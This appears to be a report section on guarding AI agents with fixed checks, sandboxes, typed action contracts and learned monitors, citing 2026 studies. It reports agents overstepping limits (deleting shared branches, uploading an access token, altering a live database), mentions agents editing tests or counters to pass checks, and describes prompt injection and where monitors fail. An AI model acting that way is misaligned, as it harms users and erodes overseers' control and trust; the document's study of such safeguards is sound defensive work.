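
If something else checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, the agent can be deployed with less concern that it may behave differently at work than in tests. Shields and fallback controllers do this for cars and robot arms, whatever the learned controller proposes. How well they could work for an AI agent depends mostly on the agent's job.

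### What the methods need

A shield needs a rule that somebody can write down and a bounded set of actions to check against it. A fallback needs a trusted controller and a safe state to stop in. Tests and operating records predict future behavior well only if the operating domain is stable.

| | Customer-service agent | Coding agent | Personal agent with email and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Yes for refunds, no for good advice | Yes for which folders it may change, no for "add no bugs" | Yes for spending, no for tactful email |
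| Bounded actions | A short list of tools, plus free text | Almost any command, but developers can restrict where it acts | Almost any website or message |
| Trusted fallback | Trained staff, if enough are on duty | A developer | The user, who may be asleep |
| Safe state | Usually, if it has changed nothing yet | The last saved version of the code | An unsent draft or an unpaid basket |
| Stable domain | Fairly, while products and policies stay the same | One codebase, which the agent keeps changing | No |

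The customer-service agent is the most similar to the machines in earlier sections, but even it can't always stop safely. If it has cancelled a passenger's old flight but not yet booked the new one, it has to finish the rebooking or get help, much as a walking robot can't simply cut its power.

A coding agent can run commands that do almost anything, so developers restrict where it can act rather than which commands it can run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex can read files, edit inside one chosen folder and run local commands within that boundary (a "sandbox"), and it needs approval for anything else.

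The personal agent is the hardest case, partly because strangers can write to it. As Ericsson explains, a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream, so it may follow a command hidden in an email or a web page. Unlike fog that causes a car to crash, such a command may be intended to make the agent fail.

### A limit on refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to 100 euros, at most 50 a day, and has it pass all other requests to staff. If the agent issues $n$ refunds in a day and the amounts are $r_1, \dots, r_n$, then

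$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \le 50 \times 100 = 5{,}000 \text{ euros}.$$

This holds whatever the model does, so the shop doesn't need to understand how the model works. The argument is also simpler than the proof of a safe following distance, which depends on assumptions about brakes and other drivers.

The limit holds only if the payment system enforces it, every refund the agent can trigger passes through that system, and the agent cannot edit the count. Two copies of the agent could each read a count of 49 and both issue the fiftieth refund, so the system has to reserve a place in the count before it pays. The limit also resets at midnight, so the agent could pay out 10,000 euros in the few minutes just before and after.

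The limit does not ensure that the refunds are right. The agent could still send all 5,000 euros to fraudsters, or split a 300-euro claim that should have gone to staff into three refunds of 100 euros. It could also wrongly refuse valid claims. If it refused 20 a day averaging 60 euros, customers would lose 1,200 euros a day, and the refund total would look better than before.

Disclosing data doesn't count towards the limit either, so the agent could tell one customer another's home address without reaching it. The shop can prevent some disclosures with a second fixed rule, such as one that gives the agent access only to the logged-in customer's records. Wrong refusals are harder to prevent, because a rule that could identify every valid claim would do most of the agent's job. The shop would have to check a share of the agent's decisions, perhaps choosing them with an oversight policy like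 the ones that READY tests.

Staff are the fallback, so there must be enough of them. If a fraudster uses up the 50 refunds the agent is allowed to issue by nine in the morning, every later request goes to staff, who may have planned for a tenth as many.

### Fixed checks in front of the tools

Many firms put their rules in the agent's instructions and leave the agent to apply them. This reduces violations by widely varying amounts but doesn't guarantee compliance. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden actions in over 98% of the threatening cases when it didn't have the policy, and in 13% to 15% when it did. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases, but one model's rate was still 85%.

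Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, instead put fixed checks between an agent and the airline booking tools in a benchmark. These tools accept any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With a small model, GPT-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. Each check reads the proposed action and the current booking, then allows the action or rejects it with a reason. One check blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow.

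Four such checks raised the share of successful attempts from 29.6% to 42.0%. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the evidence for that gain is weaker. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The check is based on the booking rather than the customer's claims, and agents with it succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 for agents without it.

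The checks varied widely in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation check's rejections were correct, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 were wrong. Because each check is a fixed rule, it repeats its errors whenever the same case comes up. Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they used to write them, so the checks could perform worse on new tasks.

The agent can't learn from a rejection how to do the task properly. In one task, the same check kept rejecting the agent's actions, and all five attempts failed. The checks also allow an action if their own code crashes, which avoids new false alarms but would break the guarantee in the refund example.

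### Typed action contracts

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) go further and give the agent no direct access to a company's systems. The agent can only request actions from a published list. Each action has a "typed contract" that specifies what information it needs, who may use it, how the software checks the request, and which part of the company's own software carries it out. If a user isn't allowed to create clients, that action doesn't appear on their agent's list. The software can also hold riskier actions until a person confirms them.

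The experiment used GPT-4o-mini on 25 tasks in a real business application. The table compares the full system with the same system with permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off.

| | With the limits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 | 17 |
| Harmful actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person had to step in | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per routine action | 6.0 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

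The limits helped the agent finish its work. When a request for a new client lacked an email address, the full system returned a list of the missing fields, and the agent asked the user for them. Without the limits, the agent received only a general error message and guessed, succeeding on the third attempt. A firm that adopts these contracts may therefore improve both performance and predictability, though with more interruptions.

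Both harmful actions affected the wrong client. If a user asks the agent to change John's phone number and three clients are named John, a permission check will allow a change to any of them, because the user may edit all three. The full system is meant to list the matching clients and ask which one the user means. It did so in three of four ambiguous cases, so this protection is less reliable than the permission filter, which depends only on code.

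The experiment is small, with one attempt per task, and chance alone would put both harmful actions in the version without limits about a quarter of the time. Sohail and Haider also built the system they tested. The result for permissions is still convincing, because an agent can't choose an action the software doesn't offer, but the gain in completed tasks needs a larger test.

*SOCpilot* (2026) found something similar when language models proposed responses to security incidents. A fixed check brought policy violations close to zero without reducing how much of the task the models covered. All the violations concerned actions that required approval, such as restoring a machine, and software can easily check whether an approval exists. Rules about whether a machine should be restored would be much harder to write.

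### Learning when to step in

Developers train a second model to monitor the agent for harms that can't be reduced to a simple rule. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one that chooses "continue", "ask" or "stop" before each of the agent's actions.

Imagine that an agent has to email a sales report to a colleague. It opens the customer database, as the task requires, then picks an outside address that resembles the colleague's, and finally sends the report. In training, StepSafe gets a score for its choice at each step:

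- When the agent opens the database, "continue" earns +1 and the other two choices −1, because nothing is wrong yet.
- When the outside address appears, "ask" earns +1, "stop" +0.5 and "continue" −1.
- When the agent is about to send, only "stop" earns +1. Asking is now too late and costs as much as continuing.

Training compares each choice StepSafe makes only with other choices it might have made at the same point, so a later mistake doesn't count against an earlier correct decision. StepSafe also writes rules to explain its recurring false alarms. Training keeps a rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms it is tested on and none of the real violations matched with them.

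Gu and colleagues tested several guards on 4,033 recorded runs. The table shows how often each guard failed to step in before harm occurred and how often it interrupted a run that was safe throughout.

| Guard | Harm missed | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, a general model | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
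| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard, an earlier guard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ShieldAgent, an earlier guard | 4.7% | 65.3% |

ShieldAgent misses little harm because it flags nearly everything. StepSafe strikes a better balance between missing harm and interrupting safe runs than the earlier open guards, but Claude Sonnet 5 interrupts less than half as many safe runs as the larger version of StepSafe and misses about the same amount of harm. StepSafe's advantage is that a firm can run it on its own modest hardware.

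Typically, about half the runs in such tests are unsafe, a far higher share than in normal work. If only 10 in 1,000 runs were unsafe, the larger StepSafe would stop about 8 of them in time and interrupt about 250 safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5 would also stop about 8 and would interrupt about 114 safe ones. Few firms would accept either guard for routine work without a way to limit what it checks.

Some of the successes may also be luck, since Gu and colleagues note that an early stop can concern something unrelated to the eventual harm. In a separate analysis of the smaller version, about a fifth of the unsafe runs ended two or more steps before the last moment at which stopping would help. Because the runs were recorded, they also can't show what would have happened after StepSafe asked a question.

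### False alarms and missed harm

Developers of learned guards can usually reduce the number of acceptable actions blocked by letting more unacceptable ones through, or the reverse. Anthropic's guard for its coding agent, Claude Code, is called auto mode and works in two stages. According to figures reported by gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the full version 0.4%. In a session of 200 actions, that would mean about one needless interruption instead of 17. But the full version also let through 17% of real overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate for the full version could easily be 10% or 25%.

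The miss rate depends even more on the test. Anthropic later reported that auto mode missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands planted in a study. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises an outside test that used tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together. In that test, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked about 20% of those it should have allowed. A firm can't tell from any single figure how often the guard will fail in its own work.

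An engineer can read a fixed guard's rule and work out which cases it will get wrong. This makes the guard more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gave the same facts to a set of logical rules, a hand-written scoring system and a language model, and tested whether each could judge if an agent's action should go ahead. All three were right in all 20 scenarios. Some scenarios combined two actions that are harmless separately, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server. Removing the rules about combinations substantially reduced performance.

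Twenty scenarios are too few to tell three good methods apart, and someone had already turned each tool's behaviour into neat facts. The experiment suggests that much of the difficulty is in getting those facts. In a related test of which tools to admit, information from the tools' source code exposed more risks but also led the logical rules to block more harmless tools.

OpenAI combines the two kinds of guard in Codex. The fixed sandbox comes first, and a learned reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After those rejections, Codex found a safer way to proceed four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without the reviewer, it would have asked 720 times. The reviewer's false alarms are tolerable because most actions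 never reach it, but its misses still matter because every action it reviews would leave the sandbox if approved.

### When people are too slow to approve

Human approval works only if the person has time to think. When agents act faster than people can react, Ericsson advises operators to use algorithmic guards that don't contain a language model, reasoning that text can't corrupt them. The airline experiment supports this, since the false story that misled the agent had no effect on the check. But a fixed guard can fail if it relies on information the agent can change. If an agent can edit the record that marks a cell as empty, a rule against switching off busy cells offers little protection.

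Telecom networks are well suited to fixed guards because many of their limits are numbers, like the range of an antenna's tilt. But agents there also diagnose faults, and nobody can write a simple rule for a correct diagnosis. TM Forum describes a project, Building trust in ANL4, that is meant to make agents trustworthy enough for Level 4 networks. The agents use language models trained on operators' procedures, look up relevant documents, and work with a digital twin of the network. They also record their reasoning so that staff can inspect it.

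The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison has used such agents to manage faults in the parts of its network that produce 80% of incidents. It reports 20% faster repairs, 20% fewer major incidents and a 30% gain in the efficiency of its operations centre. Unlike the results of most agent studies, these come from a working network. However, the account doesn't include a comparison with a similar network without agents, or figures for how often the agents got a diagnosis wrong or a guardrail stopped them. The results therefore suggest that agents can be useful to an operator, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the agents' mistakes.

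### Agents that people use anyway

The wide release of personal agents suggests that predictability is not a general condition for deployment. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they were available worldwide on several paid plans by 2 December and switched on by default for large companies. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

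A dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that it can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. Nobody could list every situation such an agent might encounter, let alone test them all.

A dot's authority is limited, however. When it looks for useful things to do in the background, its tools can read but not change anything. For purchases, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Steele (2026), *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. A payment token replaces the card details, which protects the card number but doesn't stop anyone approving a bad purchase. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time. Its workplace agents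 also need approval by default before they change data, though whoever sets up the agent can alter this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

Firms are giving coding agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and that the health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. It also suggests that having users approve every action may never have been much protection. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

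The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer whose company's database is at stake. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. But the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions and only about 5% after 50 requests, and that drop is hard to explain by the test setting alone.

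If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user about each action. This fallback did far worse than auto mode in Anthropic's own study, whereas in the Simplex design the fallback is the part that engineers trust most. People may pay more attention after several blocks, but the study didn't test that.

### What stands in for predictability

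Quick checking explains part of this willingness. Suppose a coding agent completes 70% of its tasks correctly, each correct result saves a developer four hours, and checking any result takes 20 minutes. The developer saves an average of $0.7 \times 240 - 20 = 148$ minutes per task without knowing beforehand which tasks will fail. If checking took three hours, the developer would lose an average of 12 minutes per task, even though the agent would be just as predictable.

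Test suites further reduce the work of checking, because a project with thousands of automatic tests can reject many bad changes before a person sees them. Adobe, for instance, has agents build and verify its pricing pages before engineers review the finished changes. Like scenario tests for cars, these tests cover only what somebody thought to include, and an agent that is allowed to edit them could make a bad change pass.

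Mistakes in code are also often reversible, since developers keep earlier versions. If an agent works overnight on a separate copy of the code, the worst likely outcome is a night's lost work. It can do more harm when it acts outside that copy. Anthropic has recorded cases in which its agents deleted shared branches of code, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. In each case the model had taken more initiative than the user wanted.

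Consumers have fewer of these protections. They can check a shopping basket quickly, but they can't take back an email or an address that an agent has disclosed to a stranger. They also carry part of the risk, because a person who approves an agent's purchase has taken part in the decision and may bear the loss if it was a bad one. A supplier whose customers bear such losses doesn't need to predict its product's behavior as well before releasing it.

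Even the suppliers of AI agents recommend further checks where a mistake would be expensive and permanent. Anthropic writes that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may review these changes better than the testers did if they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions, but 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work.
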